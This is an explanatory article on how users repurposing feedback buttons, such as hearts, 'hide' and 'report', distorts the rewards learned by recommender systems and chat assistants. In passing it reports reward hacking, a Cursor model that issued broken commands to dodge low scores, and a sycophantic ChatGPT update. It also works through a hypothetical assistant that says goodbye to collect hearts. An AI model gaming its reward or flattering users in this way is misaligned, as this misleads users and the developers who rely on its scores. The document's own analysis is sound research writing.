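# When users repurpose feedback buttons, and what that does to learned reward

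## How a button press becomes a learned reward, and what counts as repurposing

Feedback buttons are one-tap controls, such as a thumb, a heart, a star, "hide", "report" or "not interested". An online service records each press as a judgement of the item on screen. Recommender systems, which pick posts and videos for each user, learn from these records what to show. Moderation systems use them to find posts that may break a platform's rules, and companies that run chat assistants use them to train the assistants. In each case, engineers have to assume what people mean when they press a button, but people often mean something else. They hide a post because they have finished reading it, or press a heart because the conversation is over. If a system treats every press as a judgement of quality, it learns from judgements these users didn't make.

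### From the press to the learned reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole path from button press to learned reward for one button, the heart that users of Meta's chat assistant can attach to an answer. The app logs each heart with the answer, the user's latest message and up to ten turns of conversation. Engineers then label each answer 1 if it received a heart and 0 if it didn't. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so nearly all the zeros come from people who pressed nothing, whether because they disliked the answer, didn't care or didn't know the heart existed.

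The next step is to train a model that predicts presses. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, raised the share of hearted answers among them to 10 per cent so that the model would see enough of them, and trained a language model of eight billion parameters to give any answer a number *p* between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss

−[ *s* log *p* + (1 − *s*) log(1 − *p*) ],

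where *s* is the label. Over many examples this loss is lowest when *p* equals the share of similar answers in the training set that received a heart. Since the engineers had enriched that set, *p* overstates the real chance (an answer with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a heart would come out at about one in ten), but the order of the answers survives. The formula contains no term for quality. Whatever regularly leads people to press the heart, for any reason, raises the score.

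A reward model is a model trained on human feedback to score outputs, and its score is the learned reward. Most reward models for chat assistants learn from comparisons instead of buttons. Paid annotators see two answers to the same message and choose one, and training pushes the chosen answer's score above the other's. The annotators work from written guidelines on what to judge, while a user who presses a heart button has only the icon to go by.

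Engineers turn the learned reward into behaviour by adjusting a system, usually called the policy, so that it earns a higher learned reward. For a chat assistant, the policy is the language model, and the method is reinforcement learning. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely in future and the lower-rated ones less likely. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard handbook, divides the whole process into three steps: train a language model that can follow users' requests, train a reward model on human preferences, then optimise the language model against the reward model.

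The heart is seldom the only reward. In Han and colleagues' trials, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and the predicted heart 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. The policy wrote four candidate answers to each prompt, and the update used the one that the relevant reward model scored highest, with a penalty to keep the policy from moving too far from its starting point. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of prediction more gently in *CharacterFlywheel*, their work on the character chatbots that Meta runs in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They used the predicted thumbs-up to help choose which answers would become training examples, but did not use it in reinforcement learning itself.

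Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, converts users' responses into reward signals and can ship a retrained model as often as every five hours. These signals include more than button presses, such as whether an edit stays in the user's code. With releases this frequent, a misread signal can affect the product the same day.

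A feed can skip the trial-and-score stage and sort posts directly by predicted presses. According to Meta's description of its *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated June 2026), the software gathers the posts available to a user, selects about 500 with a lightweight model, predicts how the user will respond to them and ranks them by a relevance score. One of the predictions is whether the user will click "show more". Because one input to that prediction is how often users have already clicked "show more" on the post, one person's press can move the post in another person's feed.

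X has published the code of its "For You" feed, most recently in May 2026, and there the arithmetic is explicit. A model estimates the chance that the user will take each of fifteen actions on a post, including a like, a reply, a click on "not interested", a block and a report. The ranking score is then

score = Σ *wᵢ* · P(*actionᵢ*),

with positive weights *w* for actions such as likes and reposts and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. Suppose, with invented weights, that a like counts 1 and a report counts −50. A post with a 5 per cent chance of a like and a 0.2 per cent chance of a report scores 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so the rare report outweighs a like that is twenty-five times as probable. With weights of that sort, it matters a good deal why people report.

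A report can also queue a post for human review. Facebook once worked through reports largely in the order they came in. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), software now ranks reported posts together with posts found by Facebook's own detectors. Meta names three factors in the ranking: how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. The reviewers' decisions then become training data for the detectors. When a person reviews a report, the detector learns from that person's decision and not directly from the button press, as a feed does, so a groundless report mostly just takes up reviewing time. Meta's software handles some user reports without a reviewer, however, and those reports lack this safeguard.

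### Intended meaning and repurposing

The intended meaning of a button is what its designers assume a press conveys about the item. Companies rarely publish these meanings, but Nie and colleagues list the ones for their buttons. A thumbs-up marks a response as "helpful or accurate", a heart marks it as high-quality and emotionally resonant, and a thumbs-down marks it as poor, inaccurate or unhelpful. Facebook's "report" button is for posts that a user thinks are spam, false news or violations of the Community Standards. Users seldom see such definitions when they press a button. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined the feedback tools of 32 generative AI products and found that unclear terminology was common. They also note that an up-or-down vote doesn't show which aspect of an answer the rater was judging.

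Repurposing is pressing a button to say or do something other than its intended meaning. The word carries no blame. Most of the people who do it have a sensible aim and no better button. Their aims fall into five kinds:

1. Another function: a user hides a post after reading it, the way one archives an email.
2. Another judgement: a reader reports an accurate article as false news because the reader disagrees with it.
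3. A social act: a user puts a heart on an assistant's last message by way of goodbye.
4. Steering: a viewer hearts a video they did not enjoy, to get more from a creator they like.
5. Attack: a network of accounts in Vietnam, which Meta (2021) removed, coordinated false reports against activists and other critics of the government.

Archiving happens because some buttons have two effects. "Hide" on Facebook removes a post from the user's view and also reduces similar posts in the feed. Someone who only wants to tidy their view also gets fewer similar posts, perhaps without knowing it.

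Every press on a personalised service shapes what comes next, so steering needs a sharper definition. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) provides one by distinguishing naive users from strategic ones. A naive user considers only the current item and takes whatever action brings the most satisfaction at that moment. Strategic users choose actions to maximise their total satisfaction over the whole run of recommendations, based on a belief about how the algorithm works. Their press changes if that belief changes, even when the item and their taste stay the same. Strategic users include the viewer who hearts a creator's weaker video and the listener who withholds a like from a favourite song for fear of hearing nothing else.

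Whether steering the feed counts as repurposing depends on the button. Facebook offers "show more" and "show less" for adjusting the feed, so steering with them is the intended use. "Not interested" is less clear. Some of the 34 people interviewed for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) pressed it to get a more varied feed after a run of similar posts. A person can do that and still like the subject, so a ranking model that treats the press as dislike of the subject can infer the wrong preference.

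Repurposing also differs from reward hacking, in which a policy raises the learned reward without achieving what the reward's designers wanted to measure. Jackson and colleagues give an example that involves no repurposed button. Cursor's pipeline used to discard any example in which the model had issued an invalid command, and training produced a model that avoided bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it would probably have failed. Repurposing gives a policy more ways to hack the reward. For example, if users press the heart button to say goodbye, a policy can get hearts by saying goodbye first.

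### Random slips and biased ratings

Two other faults in feedback data look the same as repurposing in a log. The first is random error, such as tapping the wrong icon. If slips are equally likely on every item, they blur the difference between good and bad items without reversing it, and the difference becomes clear again with more data.

An experiment by Nie and colleagues shows that a reward model can tolerate some scattered disagreement among annotators. Three annotators judged each of a set of answer pairs. One reward model trained only on the pairs where all three agreed, and another trained on every pair, using one annotator's verdict picked at random. On test pairs with unanimous verdicts, the first model chose the annotators' preferred answer 70.86 per cent of the time and the second 70.96 per cent, against 66.84 per cent for a model without this training. The random verdicts did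 no visible harm, although the second model also had more training data because its set included the pairs on which annotators disagreed. All the annotators were answering the same question, so the result is good evidence about scattered disagreement but not about people who press a button for a different purpose.

Farewell hearts are different because users give them to a particular kind of message. They are an example of content-dependent error, which is labelling error whose rate varies with features of the item, so it does not average out. Collecting ten times as many hearts would only give a more exact estimate of how much people like to end on a heart. Slips can depend on content too. For example, if "report" were right beside "share", the most shared posts would collect the most accidental reports.

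The other fault is bias in ratings that users give honestly. When OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal in an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, the model became markedly sycophantic. OpenAI concluded that user feedback, which "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses", had probably amplified the shift. A user who gives a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them has not repurposed the button, since they think the answer is good and are rating it as good. Refusals raise a similar problem. Han and colleagues found that their heart model sometimes gave low scores to entirely proper refusals, since people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart. Filtering the training data barely helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

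We can often tell these cases apart by imagining how the person who pressed the button would answer the question its designers had in mind. For someone who has reported an article, that question is "Do you believe this is false?" A person whose finger slipped never meant to report it. A partisan who sincerely believes the article is false would answer yes, and is a biased judge. A partisan who would answer "no, but it shouldn't be up" has repurposed the button. All three leave the same entry in the log, so we can rarely tell from logs alone how common repurposing is. Some people could not say whether they believe the article is false or just want it taken down.

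The distinction matters because a remedy for one fault can be useless against another. Collecting more presses, or using more raters per item, helps with random slips but not with agreeable answers, which require a different judge or a second reward that counters them. Asking users what they meant doesn't help with agreeable answers either, because flattered users will truthfully say they liked the answer. It does help with repurposed presses, because the reply determines the remedy. People who hide posts to tidy up need an archive button. A press meant as steering is still useful if the system treats it as a request about future items and not as a verdict on this one. Dealing with an attack requires checking who is pressing and whether they act together. A questionnaire would be useless there because the attackers would lie.

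### Several meanings at once

Repurposing often involves no change over time, because a button can have several meanings at once. When Han and colleagues read through the hearted messages in their training data, they found three typical sorts: messages with a warm or encouraging tone, messages that closed a conversation pleasantly, and factual answers that users seemed to think correct. All three have the same label of 1, and one message can belong to more than one sort. Li and colleagues note that people may like a post out of appreciation or to inform the algorithm of their tastes, and one person could do both with the same tap.

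Semantic drift is a change in the mix of meanings users give a button, over time or between groups of users. If a third of hearts are farewells both this year and next, the button is ambiguous but has not drifted. It has drifted if the share rises to half, or if it is a third among adults and two thirds among teenagers. Comparing this month's presses with last month's therefore won't detect a mix of meanings that has stayed the same since the button launched.

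## What several meanings behind one button do to the reward, in theory

A model trained on presses learns how often people press the button on each kind of item. When the button has several meanings, that one number adds together presses of different sorts. Let *m* be something a viewer might want to express, such as thanks or a goodbye, with "nothing" as one of the possibilities. The chance of a press on an item *x* is then

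P(press | *x*) = Σₘ P(*m* | *x*) · P(press | *m*).

The first factor is the share of viewers of *x* who want to express *m*. The second is the chance that such a viewer uses this button to do it. If 40 per cent of viewers appreciate an answer and 0.3 per cent of those press the heart, appreciation produces hearts on 0.12 per cent of views. Each further reason for pressing adds another term, and the learned reward is the sum. Whether the extra terms do harm depends on whether they vary from item to item.

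### When error leaves the ranking intact

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed the harmless case. Each example has a true label, positive or negative, but the learner sees a version in which some labels have flipped. A true positive turns negative with probability *a* and a true negative turns positive with probability *b*, and both rates are the same for every item. If *t* is the true rate of positives on an item, the observed rate is

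(1 − *a*)*t* + *b*(1 − *t*) = *b* + (1 − *a* − *b*)*t*.

This is a straight line in *t*, and it slopes upwards as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1, an item with a true rate of 80 per cent shows 58 per cent, and one with a true rate of 40 per cent shows 34 per cent. The gap narrows from 40 points to 24, but the better item still ranks first. When *a* + *b* equals 1, the line is flat and the labels carry no information. When it is above 1, the ranking reverses.

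Noisy labels do change the true rate that a fixed cut-off corresponds to. In the same example, a system that accepts items with an observed rate above 50 per cent accepts only those with a true rate above 67 per cent. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), which applies this theory to astronomy, concludes that finding the right cut-off is the only difficulty, because the learner can get an optimal scoring function directly from the noisy labels. This difficulty matters for a moderation system that removes posts above a certain score, but not for a feed that only ranks posts.

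Mislabelled examples also increase the amount of data the learner needs. In the bounds that Natarajan and colleagues prove, the part of the learner's error due to having too few examples is proportional to 1/(1 − *a* − *b*). That part usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so if 1 − *a* − *b* halves, the learner needs about four times as much data to make up for it. With enough data, the methods work well. On an artificial dataset, theirs classified more than 88 per cent of examples correctly after 40 per cent of the labels had been corrupted.

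The model also covers people who appreciate an answer but don't press the heart. If only 0.3 per cent of those who appreciate an answer press it, *a* is 0.997. If accidental hearts are rarer still, say *b* = 0.0001, the sum stays below 1 and the order is preserved. A service with millions of users can therefore learn from a button that almost nobody presses, provided that the people who do press it are equally likely to do so for every kind of answer they appreciate.

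### When the error depends on the item

Repurposing breaks that condition because how people use the button depends on the item. They press it to say goodbye on messages that say goodbye, and to archive posts they have finished reading. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, let both flip rates vary with the item. The formula stays the same except that *a*(*x*) and *b*(*x*) replace *a* and *b*, but each item then has its own line, so the order of the items may not be preserved.

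In one of their examples, the flip rate is half the true rate, for positives and negatives alike. An item with a true rate of 90 per cent has 45 per cent of its labels flipped, so its observed rate is 54 per cent. An item with a true rate of 70 per cent has 35 per cent flipped, so its observed rate is 56 per cent. The worse item ranks higher, even though no label is more likely to be wrong than right.

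Menon and colleagues also found two cases in which varying error does no lasting damage. In the first, positives and negatives on the same item flip equally often, and less than half the time, so an item with a true rate above 50 per cent still has an observed rate above 50 per cent. Yes-or-no decisions by majority therefore stay correct, but this doesn't help with hearts, because even the best answers get a press from far fewer than half of the people who see them. In the second, the ranking of items stays correct if flips depend only on an item's true rate and are most common on borderline items, given a further condition on how the two flip rates differ. This describes annotators who struggle with hard cases fairly well, but not farewell hearts, because whether a message says goodbye has little to do with how good it is.

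An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose 40 per cent of users appreciate a good answer and 20 per cent appreciate a poor one, and 0.3 per cent of those who appreciate an answer press the heart to show it. Some answers also include a goodbye. Suppose 12 per cent of users want to return a good farewell and 6 per cent want to return a poor one, and 1 per cent of those users press the heart to do so.

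| Answer | Hearts for appreciation | Hearts for goodbye | Total, as a share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, ordinary | 0.06% | 0 | 0.06% |
| Good, ordinary | 0.12% | 0 | 0.12% |
| Poor, farewell | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.12% |
| Good, farewell | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.24% |

A reward model trained on these hearts gives a poor answer with a farewell the same score as a good answer without one. If a policy has written a poor answer, adding "bye" raises the reward as much as making the answer good, and is far easier. If the answer is already good, adding "bye" raises the reward by twice as much.

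If adding a goodbye did not make an answer worse, the assistant would be slightly tiresome but would still favour good answers over poor ones. The harm is greater when the goodbye spoils the answer, for example by ending a conversation before the user's problem is solved. Turning a good ordinary answer into a poor farewell leaves the learned reward at 0.12 per cent, so the two are tied. If users returned goodbyes a little more often, the farewell's reward would be higher. A second reward for helpfulness could break the tie if its weight were large enough. A later section describes Han and colleagues' trials with Meta's heart button, which tested a mixture of this kind on real users.

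### When a few people do most of the pressing

The mixture also depends on who presses the button. Suppose a feed with a "hide" button has 1,000 users. Of these, 950 hide one post each because they dislike it, and the other 50 use the button to archive, hiding 108 posts each. The archivers account for 5,400 of the 6,350 hides, so 5 per cent of the users produce 85 per cent of the hides. If the archivers dislike a tenth of what they hide, 540 of their hides express dislike. Adding the other users' 950 gives 1,490, or about 23 per cent of all hides.

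In a survey, 95 per cent of these users would truthfully say that they use "hide" on posts they dislike, but an engineer who treated every hide as dislike would be wrong about three hides in four. (The next section covers the real figures Facebook has disclosed for its "hide" button.) It would help to give each hide less weight the more often its user hides posts, and a later section discusses such reliability weights.

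If every post had the same audience, the archivers would add a constant number of hides to each one, which would be harmless. But some posts reach more archivers than others. Suppose each user sees 120 posts, so that archivers hide 90 per cent of what they see and the others hide 0.8 per cent. A post whose viewers include 5 per cent archivers then has a hide rate of 5.3 per cent. With 10 per cent archivers, the rate is nearly 9.8 per cent. Dislike accounts for only about 0.4 of the extra 4.5 percentage points. A ranking model that pools hides across users would demote the second post mainly because more archivers saw it.

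A model that makes separate predictions for each user avoids part of this problem. If an archiver hides 90 per cent of posts regardless of content, every post gets the same penalty and the order doesn't change. But many people archive only what they have read. For them, the model would predict the most hides for the posts they are most likely to read, and would rank those posts lower.

### What preference learning does with hidden context

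Reward models trained on comparisons face a related problem. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe it as hidden context, meaning information that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. Hidden context can include the annotator's identity or the standard they judged by. The meaning of a button press also fits the definition, since users know whether they pressed the heart to say thank you or goodbye, but the log doesn't record it.

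The usual method assumes that each answer has a single utility *u*, and that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B with probability e^*u*(A) / (e^*u*(A) + e^*u*(B)). If annotators judge by different standards, there may be no set of utilities that fits their choices. Training still produces a score for every answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, these scores rank answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that here is an answer's average chance of beating another answer.

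In an invented example, answer A is correct but curt, B is mostly correct and warm, and C is wrong but fairly warm. Sixty per cent of annotators judge by correctness and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 per cent judge by warmth and rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. B beats A 40 per cent of the time and C every time, so its average is 70 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although most annotators prefer A to B.

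B may well be a sensible compromise. But the engineers never chose Borda's rule, and it can also go wrong by ignoring how much an answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Each comparison counts the same, so the reward model learns to favour answers that leave the grant out, even though the information matters a great deal to the few who need it and only mildly annoys the rest. They also warn that a rule giving full weight to strong preferences would favour whoever holds the most extreme ones.

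They also ran an experiment close to the problem of one button with two meanings. They used a public Anthropic dataset of paired chatbot answers. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the pairs and the more harmless one in the other half, but both choices were labeled "preferred". The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third model on the full dataset. They then gave each model pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing harm).

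| Reward model trained on | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model judges helpfulness nearly as well as the first model, but it prefers the harmful response about seven times as often as the second model does. This is good evidence that mixing two meanings under one label changes what a reward model favours, but weaker evidence about finished assistants, because the researchers only measured the reward models' preferences and did not train a chatbot with them.

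A model trained on single presses doesn't compute a Borda count, because users haven't compared answers. It is closer to a model fitted to numerical scores by least squares, which Siththaranjan and colleagues contrast with the usual method. They prove that such a model learns the average utility over all hidden contexts. A press recorded as 1 or 0 is a very coarse score, and the loss that Han and colleagues used for hearts also leads to an average. But this is the average chance of a press, not the average benefit to the user. A student who can afford college thanks to an answer and a student who found it mildly interesting each contribute one thumbs-up. People who press more often also have more influence on the average. In the "hide" example, 50 people cast 85 per cent of the votes.

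Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons do recover the order of average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently for each. Fixed flip rates give a close counterpart for presses, since both results require that the disturbance not depend on the answer. If engineers turn presses into comparisons by pairing an answer that got a heart with one that didn't, the Borda result becomes relevant again.

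### Worse items or a changed meaning

The table of hearts above has separate columns for appreciation and goodbyes, but a log has only the totals, which other combinations could also produce. Suppose nobody uses the heart to say goodbye and farewells are better liked, with 80 per cent of users appreciating a good farewell and 40 per cent a poor one. If 0.3 per cent of those users press the heart, the totals are again 0.24 and 0.12 per cent. In that case the reward model is right, and the assistant should say goodbye more often. Both explanations predict the same number of hearts on every answer, so collecting more hearts cannot show which is correct.

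Changes over time raise the same difficulty. If hearts on ordinary good answers fall from 0.12 to 0.09 per cent of views, the assistant may have got worse, with the share of users who appreciate its answers falling from 40 to 30 per cent. Or users may be as pleased as before but use the heart less, perhaps because the app has added another button for praise. The engineers should withdraw the latest model in the first case, but in the second they should keep it and change how they interpret the heart.

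This is an identification problem, because different explanations would produce the same data, however much of it there was. Switching to comparisons doesn't solve it in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there is hidden context, even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which answer has the higher average utility. They also developed a reward model that estimates a range of utilities for each answer, and a measure of how much of the variation the answer itself explains. That measure was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for the two together. A low value is a useful warning that something is missing from the data, but it doesn't show what, or which of the competing meanings the designers should want.

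Additional signals can help if they are of the right kind. Each item has three unknowns, the true rate and the two flip rates, and a single type of label provides only one equation. *InstanT* (2023) presents a proof by Liu and colleagues that two noisy labels per item are still too few when error rates vary between items. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that three can be enough when error rates are fixed, if the labels are independent once the truth is known. Three people's hearts on the same farewell don't meet that condition, because the goodbye prompted all three. Three different kinds of evidence, such as a heart, a later survey and an expert's review, are more likely to meet it.

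Another approach is to use knowledge from outside the log. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) treats the value of a post to the user as a hidden quantity behind clicks, likes and other signals. The method can estimate that value if engineers already know, for one signal, how likely it is that the user valued the post when that signal appears. This signal is called an anchor, and the other signals are interpreted against it. The researchers applied the method to millions of Twitter users. But someone must first establish what the anchor means, which cannot be done from button presses alone.

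### Users who respond to the algorithm

So far, what people want to express has depended only on the item. For strategic users, P(*m* | *x*) also depends on what they believe about the algorithm.

The Borda example shows why someone might misreport. The annotators who judge correctness want A to win, but honest answers put B first. They can change this by all claiming to prefer C, a wrong answer, to B, a mostly correct one. B's average then drops from 0.7 to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins with 0.6. Any reward model trained on the same data would also learn that C is better than B, which nobody believes.

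Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023), in *Recommending to Strategic Users*, study the same temptation in feeds. In their model, a platform shows a new user various types of content, records what the user consumes, and then recommends one type for the future. Consuming enjoyable content is worth 1 to the user, consuming unpleasant content is worth −1, and skipping is worth 0. The platform assumes that users consume what they enjoy.

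In their main example, a majority and a minority both enjoy mainstream content, and each group also has a favourite type that the other dislikes. Suppose minority users enjoy 90 per cent of mainstream items and 90 per cent of minority items, and care twice as much about future recommendations as about the present. In equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing behaviour alone, minority users skip all mainstream content because consuming it could get them classed with the majority. They also consume every minority item, including the 10 per cent they dislike. By the model's formula, this reduces their enjoyment in the first phase from 0.6 to about 0.27. Majority users behave honestly throughout.

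The platform then infers that minority users love everything in their category and like nothing outside it. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member would do at least as well if the rest of their group consumed honestly. When the others exaggerate, a user has to show more enthusiasm to count as a member. Each user has good reason to distort their choices, but doing so makes the signal worse for the rest of the group.

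Haupt and colleagues exempt explicit feedback from this analysis. They argue that a platform can use likes, follows and "see less" buttons without worrying about strategy, because users can press a button without sitting through content they dislike. Their own survey of 100 American TikTok users suggests otherwise. About 60 per cent said they took steps to shape their feed, and 17 per cent did so through likes, follows and similar feedback. One respondent reported pressing "like" on animal and comedy videos they didn't enjoy, to get away from darker material. The respondents were older than typical TikTok users, so the percentages may not apply more widely, but even one such user shows that the exemption doesn't always hold. The exemption is safe only where the platform treats a like as a request for future videos.

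Honest feedback is not always best for users either. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender that compresses everyone's ratings into a few main patterns of taste. If most users like popular items and a minority like niche ones, the compression can discard the minority's pattern entirely. With truthful ratings, majority users then get their favourite items and minority users get popular items they don't like. If majority users agree to overrate some niche items, the system learns about the minority's tastes, and under certain conditions some users gain and nobody loses. The misleading ratings correct a flaw in the algorithm, so an engineer who filtered them out as noise would bring the flaw back.

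Strategic behaviour also limits how long a log stays useful. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) points out that platforms train new algorithms on old data, assuming that behaviour reflects only the content. If users pressed buttons to influence the old algorithm, those presses may poorly predict how they will behave under the new one. Strategic pressing is probably common enough to matter, since nearly half of the participants in the study by Cen and colleagues said they do it on real platforms.

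The usual remedy for outdated data is to retrain on new button presses. Whether repeated retraining eventually stops changing the model is a central question in the study of performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so that retraining returns the same model. Unlike Haupt and colleagues, they don't model what users want. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) explains that their approach instead assumes that behaviour changes smoothly with the model.

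One of their examples, retold here with likes and invented numbers, shows the process. Users like 70 per cent of a creator's posts when the system doesn't promote them. Promotion raises that rate by two points for every ten by which the predicted rate exceeds 50 per cent. The first model predicts 70 per cent, and its use raises the actual rate to 74 per cent. A retrained model predicts 74 per cent, and the rate becomes 74.8. Retraining settles at 75 per cent, where the predicted and actual rates match. However, the model with the smallest error on the data it produces predicts 83 per cent, although only 77 per cent of posts then get a like. Its error is smaller because the exaggerated prediction pushes users towards behaviour that is easier to predict. Neither model measures whether users are better off.

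Retraining can also fail to settle. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less, so the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Listeners would behave in roughly this way if they withheld likes from a song that the system played too often, then liked it again once it became rare. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if users respond mildly enough to changes in the model and the loss is smooth with a single, sharply curved minimum, and that it can fail to converge if any of these conditions is missing. The losses of large neural networks don't generally have that shape, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will converge for a commercial feed.

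*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a stability guarantee without assuming anything about how people respond. The alternating example has no single stable model, so the guarantee must cover something looser, such as a mixture of models. Stability among an app's current users may also not extend to other people. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the worst case, existing users fulfil the app's predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

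A stable model can also be wrong about what a press means. Suppose an assistant has learned to end every answer with "bye", and users keep pressing the heart to say goodbye back. Each new reward model predicts those hearts correctly, and training on it produces the same assistant. Since the predictions match the presses, the engineers see no error that would prompt them to look for a second meaning.

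## What platforms have disclosed about misread buttons

A model can predict button presses accurately even when the company misinterprets them, so companies have mostly discovered these mistakes by comparing presses with other evidence, such as a like from the same person or a fact-checker's verdict. The best-documented cases come from Facebook. Its staff explained some publicly, and a former employee released internal documents about another.

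### Hiding posts that people liked

In 2015, Tas and Wang of Facebook's engineering staff announced a small change to the feed in *A Better Understanding of “Hide”*. They wrote that hiding a post is usually a strong sign that someone didn't want to see it, and that most people do it only occasionally. But a small group of users hid a very large number of posts. Some hid almost everything in their feed, even posts they had already liked or commented on, which suggests that they weren't using the button to show dislike.

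To fix this, Facebook gave hides less weight for this group only. Tas and Wang reported that these users then saw more posts from their friends and from the Pages (public profiles of businesses, publishers and the like) they were connected to. Tas and Wang also warned Page owners to expect more hides, because people who hide nearly everything would have more posts to hide. Anyone judging the change by the number of hides would therefore have concluded it had made the feed worse.

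Oremus (2016), a journalist who visited the team, reported in the *Slate* article *Who Controls Your Facebook Feed* that 5 per cent of users did 85 per cent of the hiding. The invented example in the previous section used the same proportions but assumed that everyone in the 5 per cent was archiving. According to Oremus, only a small subset of the 5 per cent hid almost every post they saw, and the others may have disliked a lot of posts. Neither account gives the subset's share of all hides, so the 85 per cent is not an estimate of the share Facebook was misreading.

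Oremus also supplied the explanation that these "superhiders" were archiving posts they had read. Tas and Wang gave no motive, and neither account mentions asking the superhiders. Still, archiving would explain why someone would like a post and then hide it.

The extent of the damage from these hides is less clear. Facebook's software gave everyone's hides equal weight, and Oremus writes that the superhiders were biasing the data used for ranking. Yet Tas and Wang did not expect the correction to significantly change how widely Pages' posts spread. If they were right, the hides mainly hurt the superhiders themselves, who had been missing posts they would have enjoyed.

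Oremus also describes how Facebook tested such changes. Engineers ran a simulation, then tried the new code on a few employees and a small fraction of users, while tracking engagement, time on the site, advertising revenue and loading speed. After the launch, a "holdout group" kept the old version for weeks or months for comparison. These tests would reveal a change that drove people away, but none of the measures shows what someone meant by hiding a post.

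To learn what users meant when they pressed a button, Facebook paid a panel of about 1,000 people to rate the posts in their feeds and explain their ratings. The company had also learned that a like pressed before reading a post is a much weaker sign of approval than one pressed afterwards.

### Calling a story false out of disagreement

Facebook's option to report a story as "false news" was meant only for stories the user believed were untrue. In 2018 Tessa Lyons, the product manager responsible for fighting misinformation, said that people often chose it "simply because they disagree with the premise of a story" or because they wanted to hurt a particular publisher. The Washington Post reported her remarks in an article that the South China Morning Post also ran, as *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*.

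Facebook used these reports to help decide the order in which outside fact-checkers would examine stories. It responded to the misuse by comparing each user's past reports with the fact-checkers' verdicts. Lyons gave an example, quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook Pushes Back on Reporting About its User Trust Ranking*. If someone reports an article as false and a fact-checker confirms that it is, Facebook might give that person's later reports more weight than those of someone who indiscriminately reports many articles, including true ones.

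Facebook disclosed that the score ran from zero to one, but not how the company calculated it. In the simplest version, a user's weight would be the share of their past reports that fact-checkers had confirmed. Suppose two careful readers, each with eight in ten past reports confirmed, report one story, and twelve partisans, each with one in ten confirmed, report another. An unweighted count ranks the partisans' story first, by twelve reports to two, but adding up the weights ranks the careful readers' story first, by 1.6 to 1.2.

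Such a score measures how often people are right, whatever their reasons for reporting. If a partisan reports every article in a newspaper they hate, and eight in ten of those articles are false, the partisan gets the same weight as the careful readers. This does no harm in a fact-checking queue, where the aim is to find false stories quickly. It would matter if Facebook used the reports to learn what its users believe.

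The Post reported in its headline that Facebook was rating the trustworthiness of its users, and the company objected. Facebook called the idea that it kept a "centralized 'reputation' score" for people "just plain wrong", and said it had only developed a process against indiscriminate flagging and attempts to game the system. According to TheWrap's *Facebook Denies Ranking Its Users to Fight Fake News*, however, Facebook did not dispute the scale from zero to one and declined to explain what went into the score. The two accounts are compatible, because Lyons had said that there was no single reputation score, and Facebook told Gizmodo that the trustworthiness score applied only to people who had reported false news.

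### Reporting spam to leave a mailing list

Email providers have had the same problem with "report spam". The button is for fraud and unsolicited bulk mail, but people also press it on newsletters they signed up for and no longer want. Pressing it is often quicker than finding the unsubscribe link, and it feels safer to people who distrust the sender.

Engineers use the term "grey mail" for messages, such as newsletters, that some recipients want and others don't. A filter shared by all users cannot classify these messages correctly for everyone. If it treats every spam report as evidence that a newsletter is spam, it may start hiding the newsletter from subscribers who still read it.

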